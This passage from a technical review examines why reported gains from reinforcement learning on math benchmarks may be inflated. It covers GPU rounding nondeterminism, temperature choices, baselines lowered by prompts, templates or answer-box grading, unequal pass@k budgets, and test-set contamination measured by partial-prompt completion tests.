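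These rounding errors rarely matter for a single token. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, which is almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts, using four models and four types of GPU. Probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and the size of the variation was similar across models and GPUs.

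The longer a solution is, the more likely a rounding error is to change one of its tokens. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words in the two runs, and every later token depended on that choice.

### Twelve configurations and three number formats

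Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and three levels of a programming benchmark. They used greedy decoding with every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each of these twelve configurations in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with slightly more precision) and FP32 (a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits).

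For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the results were:

| Measure across the twelve configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the MATH-500 score | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| MATH-500 problems with differing responses | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |

In BF16, responses to the same AIME problem first differed after about 46 tokens on average. On one type of GPU alone, the model's AIME score ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. A standard deviation of 9.2 points is larger than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for this model with random sampling. A single greedy run in BF16 is therefore no more reliable than a single random sample, even though it looks deterministic.

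Running everything in FP32 fixes this but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and gave the same AIME score, 43.3%, in all six configurations they tested.

A repeatable score may be unrepresentative. When the same model sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7, it averaged between 53% and 56%. Greedy runs in BF16 averaged about 46% over six configurations, so the gap is unlikely to come from one unlucky run. The gap also supports the finding from the sweeps that temperature has a real effect.

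Other remedies keep the ordinary number formats but control the order of the additions. Thinking Machines released GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, use this approach. It can slow down a server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer cut the whole server's throughput by 56%. These routines also don't keep results consistent when the number of GPUs changes, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable size, so that most of the faster standard routines still give consistent results.

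### How much hardware moves an average

Rounding errors change individual answers, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour right answers over wrong ones. If they only add randomness, averaging over many sampled answers should remove most of their effect.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and found differences in scores that may be largely due to chance. Average scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Single runs of Open-RS1 have a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so an average of ten runs, the study's usual number, has a standard error of 1.9 points. With identical hardware, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4.4 points, and by more than 7.3 points one time in twenty. The 8-point gap is somewhat larger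 than expected, but it is the largest of several they examined. The 6-point gap for R1-Distill is well within the normal range.

Their comparison of two evaluation frameworks, the software packages that prompt the model and grade its answers, has the same weakness. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one framework and 17.7% with the other, averaged over three seeds each. Its single runs have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the difference has a standard error of 2.6. Noise alone would produce a gap of 4.5 points or more about one time in twelve. The other model they tested scored 26.6% with both frameworks. Frameworks can differ in their templates and graders, but this experiment is too small to show how much those differences affect scores. Running both graders on the same saved responses would at least measure the effect of grading without sampling noise.

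Experiments that sampled more answers per problem found smaller effects. Zhu and colleagues switched from one GPU to two with 64 answers per problem, and scores changed by less than 2 points in no consistent direction. Two-thirds of the changes were larger than the difference between two identical runs, but that is a weak test because the identical runs happened to have unusually similar scores, with four of eight AIME scores matching to the first decimal.

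Yuan and colleagues also tested sampled answers in six configurations on one type of GPU. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the AIME averages had these standard deviations between configurations:

| Answers per problem | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Expected from answer sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

They conclude that low precision adds variance on top of the intended randomness. For this model on AIME, though, the spread is about what answer sampling alone would produce, and with 64 answers, results vary least with BF16. The number of GPUs and the batch size seem to matter little once researchers average over enough sampled answers. Neither study compared types of GPU in this way, so GPU type could still have a small effect.

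### Equal settings or each model's best

Temperature affects results, so researchers have to decide which temperature makes a comparison fair. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. Balunovic and colleagues use the settings each model's provider recommends, without further tuning, to avoid overfitting to the test. A third option is to use the same settings for every model.

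Tuning sampling settings on the test itself inflates the score, as does choosing a checkpoint that way. If eleven temperatures were equally good, the noise in the sweeps would make the best score nearly 3 points too high on average. Tuning on other problems, such as older AIME exams, avoids this. Using recommended settings also avoids it, unless the developers chose them on the same test.

Equal settings sound neutral, but they can favour one model if training changes how sharply it concentrates probability on its likeliest tokens. Suppose a training method does nothing except divide every logit by 0.6. At temperature 1, the trained model then behaves exactly like the base model at 0.6. If the base model does best at 0.6, the result depends entirely on the test settings:

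| Test settings, without top-p | Base model behaves as at | Trained model behaves as at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at temperature 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Trained model wins |
| Both at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Base model wins |
| Both greedy | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Each at its best temperature | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |

The same applies to a comparison of two training methods if one sharpens the model more than the other.

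Real training does more than rescale logits. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), raising a trained model's temperature to 1.2 made it roughly as uncertain about the next token as it was before training. That adjustment accounted for only 1.6 points of the roughly 13.5-point gain. A model that sharpened the distribution over final answers, instead of individual tokens, predicted 10.2 points of it.

Sharpening final answers helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the correct answer to 66%. If the correct answer is the one with 30%, the same operation lowers it to 24%. For a distribution over complete solutions, raised to a power α, the general rule is:

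change in accuracy per unit of α = a(1 − a) × (average log-probability of correct solutions − average log-probability of wrong ones)

Here a is the current accuracy, and the log-probabilities come from the original model. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the difference in brackets to determine when sharpening helps. Accuracy rises as long as correct solutions are, on average, more likely than wrong ones.

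*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that samples from a sharpened version of a base model's distribution over whole solutions, without further training. Its single answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate, but each answer takes more computation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the approach works only when the base model is already fairly good at the task, and that it doesn't always beat lowering the temperature. So when a trained model is compared with its base model at temperature 1, some of the gain attributed to training may be achievable with better sampling alone.

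The choice of temperature also affects pass@k. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Polaris-4B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with its starting model, Qwen3-4B, on AIME 2025. Polaris ran at a temperature of 1.4. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B did not quite match Polaris's pass@k, however many answers were sampled. When Qwen3-4B's answers came from a range of temperatures, both models solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once. Polaris still had a clearly higher pass@1.

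Testing a baseline at several temperatures is a simple safeguard. In their token-substitution study, Zhang and colleagues also ran the RL-trained model at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its pass@256 was 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1%, respectively. The base model with the substituted tokens reached 67.5%, which is 6.1 points above the RL-trained model's best result. They tested that combination at only one temperature, so extra tuning doesn't explain its lead.

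## Baselines that were measured too low

Unsuitable test settings bias a comparison when they hurt one model more than the other. Sampling more answers or repeating the training doesn't remove this bias.

The base model is usually the one at a disadvantage. Suppose it solves 60% of the problems in a test but puts only 80% of its answers in the box where the grader looks. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be boxed, it scores 48%. RLVR rewards only boxed answers, so the trained model might box 98% of them, which would raise the score to 58.8% even if it solves the same problems. The whole gain of nearly 11 points would then come from the answer format, even though both models were tested with the same prompt, settings and grader.

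### An audit of seven papers

In 2025, several papers reported large improvements in reasoning from training with little or no information about which answers were correct. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, most of them of this kind. They compared each paper's score for the model before training with the score in Qwen's official releases or in standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose paper Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the seven papers reported much lower baselines than these sources did. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in these sources.

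Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the objections to each paper:

- *Spurious Rewards* trained models with random and even incorrect rewards. Its baseline was far below the model's actual performance.
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewarded a model for being confident. The base model often failed to follow the answer format used for GSM8K, and with the usual boxed format it outscored the trained model.
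- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The audit objects to the temperature and to differences between the tests before and after training.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* used the model's certainty about its own output as the reward. The trained model didn't beat the base model's official score, which Qwen obtained with worked examples in the prompt.
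- *VeriFree* trained a model to make reference answers more probable. It ran its comparison at temperature 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against.
- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* trained a model to concentrate on its likeliest outputs. The audit again objects to a very low temperature.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other answers. Its starting scores were lower than those in other tests, perhaps because of different settings.

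These objections vary in strength. The GSM8K objection is based on a specific fault and the results after correcting it, while the last is based on an unexplained discrepancy. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes had to guess what went wrong.

### A baseline of 49% or 64%

The clearest discrepancy concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training that many RLVR papers start from. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, put it at 49.4% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, reported 64.8% and 63.6%. The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the gains:

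| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| At random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| For any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, makes the same correction in round numbers. After the correction, the gain is about 15 points from correct rewards, 5 from random rewards and none from format rewards.

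Correct rewards beat random rewards by 7.7 points whichever baseline is used, so a low baseline distorts a comparison of two training methods less than it distorts a claim about how much either one improved the model. The baseline does change the relative size of the gains. Random rewards produce nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards with the lower baseline, but less than half with the higher one.

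The figure of 49.4% isn't a calculation error. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default prompt, and in an appendix they tested the same untrained model with four others:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses the grader could read | Score among readable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
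| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

With the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt, the untrained model scores 63.2%. With the default prompt, the model reached the same score only after 300 steps of training that rewarded just the presence of a box.

The last column, calculated by assuming that unreadable responses score zero, shows that readability is only part of the explanation. The model also gives better answers with some prompts than with others, and it isn't obvious why. The meaningless Latin text scored higher than every sensible prompt, although Shao and colleagues note that other randomly picked prompts don't always help.

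### Whether better settings would also lift the trained model

The audit takes the higher baseline from one test setup and the trained model's score from another. In an online discussion of the audit, a commenter pointed out that a better setup might add 15 points to every model's score, whether or not the model was trained, and leave the gain unchanged. Testing both models with the same improved setup would settle this. The commenter also found 49% believable as the base model's score, because Qwen's report gave it only 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt.

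The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH collection, not MATH-500. They agreed that retesting all the models would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained checkpoints hadn't been released. Their main point was that if different settings can raise a model's accuracy without training, a similar rise after training is poor evidence of better reasoning. The commenter came to see the audit as showing that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong.

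A small lift for every model is possible, but a 15-point lift is unlikely because it would take the model trained with correct rewards from 78.5% to about 93%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured only 82% to 84% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of this model.

The prompt experiment by Shao and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because they also trained models with each prompt and tested them with the same one. Models trained with the default, "Math Problem:" and *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompts started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but ended with similar scores, so much of the reported gain depended on a poor starting prompt. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained with one prompt would do with another, but other researchers can now test this using the released models linked in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious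 Rewards team.

The audit showed that the reported gains do not reliably measure improved reasoning, but it did not rule out that the trained models were better than their base models. The commenter was right that only testing both models under the same conditions could show whether they were. Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards and "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

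### Base models and chat templates

A chat template puts markers around a problem, and instruction-tuned models have learned to respond to them. A base model has mainly learned to continue ordinary text, so the template is unfamiliar to it.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on MATH-500 with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% without the template and 50.6% with it, close to the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 40.0%. They found the same pattern when they averaged 16 sampled answers per problem:

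| Model | MATH-500, without → with template | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.5% → 48.8% | 49.5% → 35.3% | 18.3% → 11.5% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2% → 38.2% | 40.1% → 20.8% | 11.0% → 5.4% | 7.9% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 81.8% → 82.0% | 51.3% → 50.5% | 12.3% → 12.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.9% → 73.7% | 43.1% → 44.8% | 11.7% → 12.9% | 6.7% → 5.2% |

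The template reduced the base models' scores on every test but made little difference to the instruction-tuned models. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by nearly 7 points, more than the usual difference between two training methods.

Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from adapting to the template, and that training merely returns the model to the score it gets without one. The random-reward results in *Spurious Rewards* fit this explanation. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% it scores untrained and without a template. Training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, 6.3 points above the untrained model's best score. By this rough comparison of results from two research groups, nearly four-fifths of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards only made up for the points the model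 lost by using the template.

Part of the base model's advantage without a template may come from having memorized MATH-500 problems in training. Memorization is less likely to explain why the template also lowered scores on AIME 2025, which appeared after these models.

The same experiment casts doubt on the audit's complaints about low temperatures, at least for these models. Both Qwen2.5 base models scored 1.4 to 3.7 points higher on MATH-500 with greedy decoding than with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, with or without the template. The prompt format had a much larger effect.

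### Few-shot baselines

A few-shot prompt contains several solved problems before the one the model has to answer. The model can copy their format and style without any change to its weights. Qwen's official scores for its base models come from such prompts, while RLVR papers often report scores from prompts without examples.

Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model tested without examples to a base model tested with them. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a baseline that needs no extra resources. Few-shot prompts do need some, since researchers have to choose the examples and the examples make every prompt longer, but they take very little compute compared with reinforcement learning. The argument is convincing for claims about reasoning. It matters less if the aim is a convenient model, because a model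 that answers in the right format without examples is easier to use.

When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", its MATH-500 score rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. In the paper on training with one example, the same model started at almost the same score and reached 73.6%, so the opening sentence alone produces a gain nearly two-thirds as large.

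### Grading the same answers twice

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the small-scale open research on RLVR "is to some extent about formatting". Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much, by running released base models and their RL-trained versions and grading the saved responses twice. The first grading used programs from public code, which often look for the answer only or first in a box. The second used one program that also recognises an answer stated in the text:

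format gain = gain under the public grader − gain under the broader grader

On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, a grader that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points for one model. The broader grader measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses, so the other 20.8 points came from format. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The figure was 77% when language models graded the responses in place of the broader grader.

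On MATH-500 and GSM8K, however, the format gain was close to zero for graders that read the last box. Both base and trained models had used a box in 96% to 97% of the responses where the broader grader found an answer. Overlooked answers therefore explain little of these models' gain in mathematics, although the percentages exclude responses with no readable answer. A base model can still score too low because the prompt or template makes it solve fewer problems, and regrading its saved responses can't correct that.

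Lyu's method avoids the audit's main weakness because it applies the same change to both models. It also requires only the saved responses and no further training.

### Unequal sampling budgets

A baseline can also be too low because the base model gets fewer attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

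The model in the earlier worked example solves six problems 90% of the time, six half the time and each of the other eighteen once in thirty attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@8 is 54%. A paper that reported pass@8 for the trained model and pass@1 for the base model would show a gain of 24 points even if training had changed nothing.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such mismatches as a recurring pattern. But its table of reported and standardized scores has no clear example, since all the entries use pass@1 or avg@k. Comparing avg@64 with a single run is much less of a problem, because both estimate pass@1.

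As a check, Tu and colleagues recommend saturation curves, which plot pass@k against k for both models under the same decoding settings. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had already compared base and trained models at equal k to see which problems each could solve at all. Suppose training raises the six middling problems in the example to 90% but lowers the eighteen hard ones to 1%:

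| Attempts per problem, k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 65.1% | 48.9% |
| 64 | 93.1% | 68.5% |

With one attempt each, the trained model scores 6.6 points higher than the base model, but with 16 attempts each, it scores 16 points lower. Comparing the trained model's pass@16 with the base model's pass@1 would suggest a gain of 19 points. The full curves show that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and worse at solving the others.

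Measured pass@k curves for trained and base models don't always cross. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k tested. In the same paper, a higher temperature or top-p improved pass@k at large k.

Lucky guesses also inflate the scores at large k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts per problem. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, but a program that picked answers at random would still solve about 6% of the problems within 64 attempts and 64% within 1,024.

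## Test problems the model has already seen

A model can also get a contest problem right because the problem or its answer was in its training data. Sampling more answers or testing the baseline fairly doesn't correct for this. The AIME 2024 problems and answers have been online since early 2024, and the Qwen2.5 models that many RLVR papers start from came out in September of that year.

### How contest problems get into a model

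Most leaks probably happen in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge amount of text (up to 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen family), much of it from the web. Wu and colleagues point out that such text includes GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions, and that finding and removing every copy is notoriously difficult.

Problems can also enter the training data later, through the collections that developers use for fine-tuning and RLVR. These stages need many problems with known answers, and old contests are an obvious source. NuminaMath is a public collection of about 860,000 competition problems with solutions, and Wu and colleagues also cite it as their reference for the AIME and AMC tests. Training on AIME 2010 is legitimate if the test is AIME 2025, but a large collection may include the test itself.

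Even a new contest may contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to search the web for problems from the 2025 contests and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. They say these are mostly easier problems and don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for the strong models in their table, but less reassuring for a small base model that scores 7% on AIME 2025, because the roughly two problems it solves are probably among the easiest.

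Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by choosing settings or checkpoints based on their benchmark scores. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too. Searching the training data can't reveal it.

### Why leaks distort comparisons of methods

If contamination added the same number of points to every score, it would cancel when researchers compared two training methods. It doesn't cancel if one method is better at bringing out memorized answers. Suppose a base model has memorized six of thirty problems but recalls each answer only half the time, and solves each of the other 24 problems 10% of the time. Method A makes the model recall more reliably, and method B makes it reason better:

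| Model | Recall of the 6 memorized problems | Success on the other 24 | Score on this test | Score on a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| After method A | 90% | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| After method B | 50% | 15% | 22% | 15% |

Method A scores 4 points higher than method B on the leaked test, although only method B improved the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues believe that an effect like method A's explains why even random rewards raised Qwen's scores.

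Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked test problems on purpose. They fine-tuned two models on solutions written by a stronger model, once with clean problems only and once with half the problems from six benchmarks added. They then trained each result with GRPO on clean problems. The average scores over the six benchmarks were:

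| Model and fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clean | 38.41% | 40.53% | +2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with leaked problems | 47.23% | 45.55% | −1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean | 33.25% | 35.37% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with leaked problems | 40.68% | 41.68% | +1.00 |

On the Qwen model, GRPO appears to help after clean fine-tuning and hurt after leaked fine-tuning, but differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The leak had a much larger effect, adding 8.8 points to the Qwen model's score and 7.4 to the Llama model's. Both gains are larger than the differences between most RLVR methods. A paper that compares two models fine-tuned on different problem collections may therefore be measuring which collection contained more of the test.

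Leaks during reinforcement learning seem less harmful, at least in short runs. When Wang and colleagues added the test problems to the GRPO stage instead, they found no significant difference from clean training. This may be because GRPO only scores the model's own answer as right or wrong, while fine-tuning trains it on a complete solution.

### The partial-prompt test

Outside researchers usually can't search a model's training data, but they can check whether the model knows a problem's text by heart. Wu and colleagues do this in four steps:

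1. Cut off the problem after the first 60% of its text (or 80% or 40%).
2. Give the model this fragment, without a chat template, and let it continue with greedy decoding.
3. Compare the continuation with the missing text. The strict measure, exact match, counts only perfect reproductions. A looser one, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct answer to the original problem.

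One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that. Mathematical skill can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's completion, because the opening words don't indicate that the question is about 2^24.

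The table gives the share of problems that two models completed exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Shown 60% | Shown 40% | Llama3.1-8B, shown 80% | Shown 60% | Shown 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
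| Minerva Math | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |

A model can sometimes guess the last fifth of an AIME problem, because many problems end with the same request for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. Llama's scores of 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 10.0% on AIME 2025 give a rough idea of how often guessing works. On AIME 2025, Qwen completed five problems and Llama completed three, which is no evidence of memorization. On AIME 2024, Qwen completed 17 and Llama completed four. Given only the first 40% of the text, Qwen still completed five of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, while Llama completed none.

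Comparing Qwen with Llama is imperfect because Llama is weaker at mathematics and might be worse at guessing how a problem ends. Comparing Qwen's results on the two AIME exams avoids this objection. The exams have the same style, but one came out before Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the other after. The model completed the text of 57% of the older exam's problems and 17% of the newer one's.

The answers are even more revealing. Wu and colleagues also sampled 16 continuations per problem and counted how many contained the correct answer:

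| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, share of each problem shown | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5% | 57.3% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0 |

On AIME 2024, the base model keeps more than three-quarters of its score when most of each problem is missing. With greedy decoding, it gets four problems right whether it sees all of the text or 40% of it. Most of its score therefore seems to come from memory, so the gains that papers report for this model on AIME 2024 are relative to a baseline that is a poor measure of its reasoning.

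### A second audit and its weak point

Tu and colleagues repeated the test on more models. Given 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the correct answer 58.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 60.0% and Qwen3-14B-Base 58.2%, compared with 2.8% for a Llama 3 model. On the newer AIME 2025, all four scored between 0 and 3.3%. Tu and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data and AIME 2025 didn't.

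The contrast is weaker than it looks, because AIME 2025 is so much harder. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 6.6% of AIME 2025 problems, or about two of the thirty, when given them in full. If it had memorized the text of every problem but none of the answers, it would complete the text of each problem perfectly and still solve only about two. If its chances were the same on all thirty problems, it would get none right about one time in eight. A score of zero is therefore compatible with the model having memorized the text of the whole exam. The low score on complete problems is better evidence that it hadn't memorized the answers.

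Exact match doesn't have this weakness, since a model can recite a problem it can't solve. The exact-match figures, which Tu and colleagues report in an appendix, support the original conclusion. When shown 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 30.0% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly and none of the AIME 2025 problems. When shown 80%, it completed three AIME 2025 problems (10.0%), and Llama completed two.

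The appendix also shows that larger models recite more. Among the Qwen3 base models, the share of MATH-500 problems completed exactly from the first 60% rises steadily with size:

| Qwen3 base model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completions | 6.4% | 10.2% | 18.8% | 29.6% | 39.8% | 45.6% |

A method that brings out memorized answers could therefore appear to work better on larger models. Many papers from 2026 start from Qwen3 base models, but switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 doesn't avoid the problem on the older tests.

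As a control, Tu and colleagues ran the same test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When shown 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions exactly and Llama completed 19.9%, so Qwen isn't better at completing questions in general. They concede that mathematics problems may follow templates more closely than factual questions do. AIME 2025 is a better control because it follows the same templates as AIME 2024.

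Both audits gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and used greedy decoding, but Wu and colleagues found that the model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, while Tu and colleagues found 41.2%. The gap might come from differences in where they cut the text or how they compared it. Either figure is strong evidence of a leak, but not a precise estimate of how much of the benchmark leaked.

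### Comparing one year's contest with the next

The partial-prompt test needs a model that will continue a fragment of text. Balunovic and colleagues used a method that needs only scores, so it also works for commercial models. They plotted each model's score on the 2024 contest against its score on the 2025 contest and compared the points with a line based on human results. Suppose contestants at a given rank got 9 of 15 problems right in 2024 and 8 of 15 in 2025. A model that scored 53% on the 2025 contest should then score about 60% on the 2024 contest.

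Many models were above this line on AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, was about 40 points above it. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

The method assumes that the contestants were equally good in both years and that a change in difficulty affects models and people equally. The second assumption may not hold, since the models in MathArena averaged 69% on number theory but only 49% on combinatorics. But a change in the mix of topics is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because replacing three combinatorics problems with number theory would raise the average model's score by only about 2 points.

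Chance is a more serious problem. The difference between scores on two AIME exams has a standard error of about nine points because of the choice of problems, and the human line removes only the part of that error that people and models share. The rest could be several points, and it would push most models in the same direction because they all answer the same problems. Thirty models above the line are therefore much weaker evidence than thirty independent results. But luck that all models share can't explain why QwQ-32B-Preview was so much further above the line than the others. Its result, together with the Qwen base models' ability to recite AIME 2024, makes a strong case for contamination, though the case is weak for a model only 10 points above the line.

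In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in proofs. Human experts graded three leading models' solutions to 145 olympiad-level problems from 2022 to 2025. Every model did worse on problems published after its training data ended. Ma and colleagues suggest that the cause is either contamination or difficulty with unfamiliar problems.

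Balunovic and colleagues also found that strong results on old contests largely carried over to new ones, and the best models in their table scored above 90% on AIME 2025. Contamination therefore doesn't mean that reasoning models owe their success to memory. The inflation matters most for the small models and small differences that papers on training methods report.

### What the detectors miss

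Failing a partial-prompt test is convincing evidence of a leak, but passing one is only weak evidence that there was no leak. Tu and colleagues call the test precise but not exhaustive, because it can miss text with the same meaning in different words.

The first problem of AIME 2025 is an example. It asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Balunovic and colleagues found a Quora question about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model trained on that page would have learned how to solve the AIME problem. A filter that removes training text sharing long runs of words with the test would keep the page, because the two versions have hardly a word in common. The partial-prompt test would miss it too, because the model's training data didn't include the exam's wording.

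Later training can also hide memorization, so testing only the finished model can miss a leak. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 53.3% of the problems exactly, and the finished Qwen3-8B completed 3.3%. The finished model was built on the base model that had seen the text, so its low rate probably means it learned to answer problems instead of continuing them.

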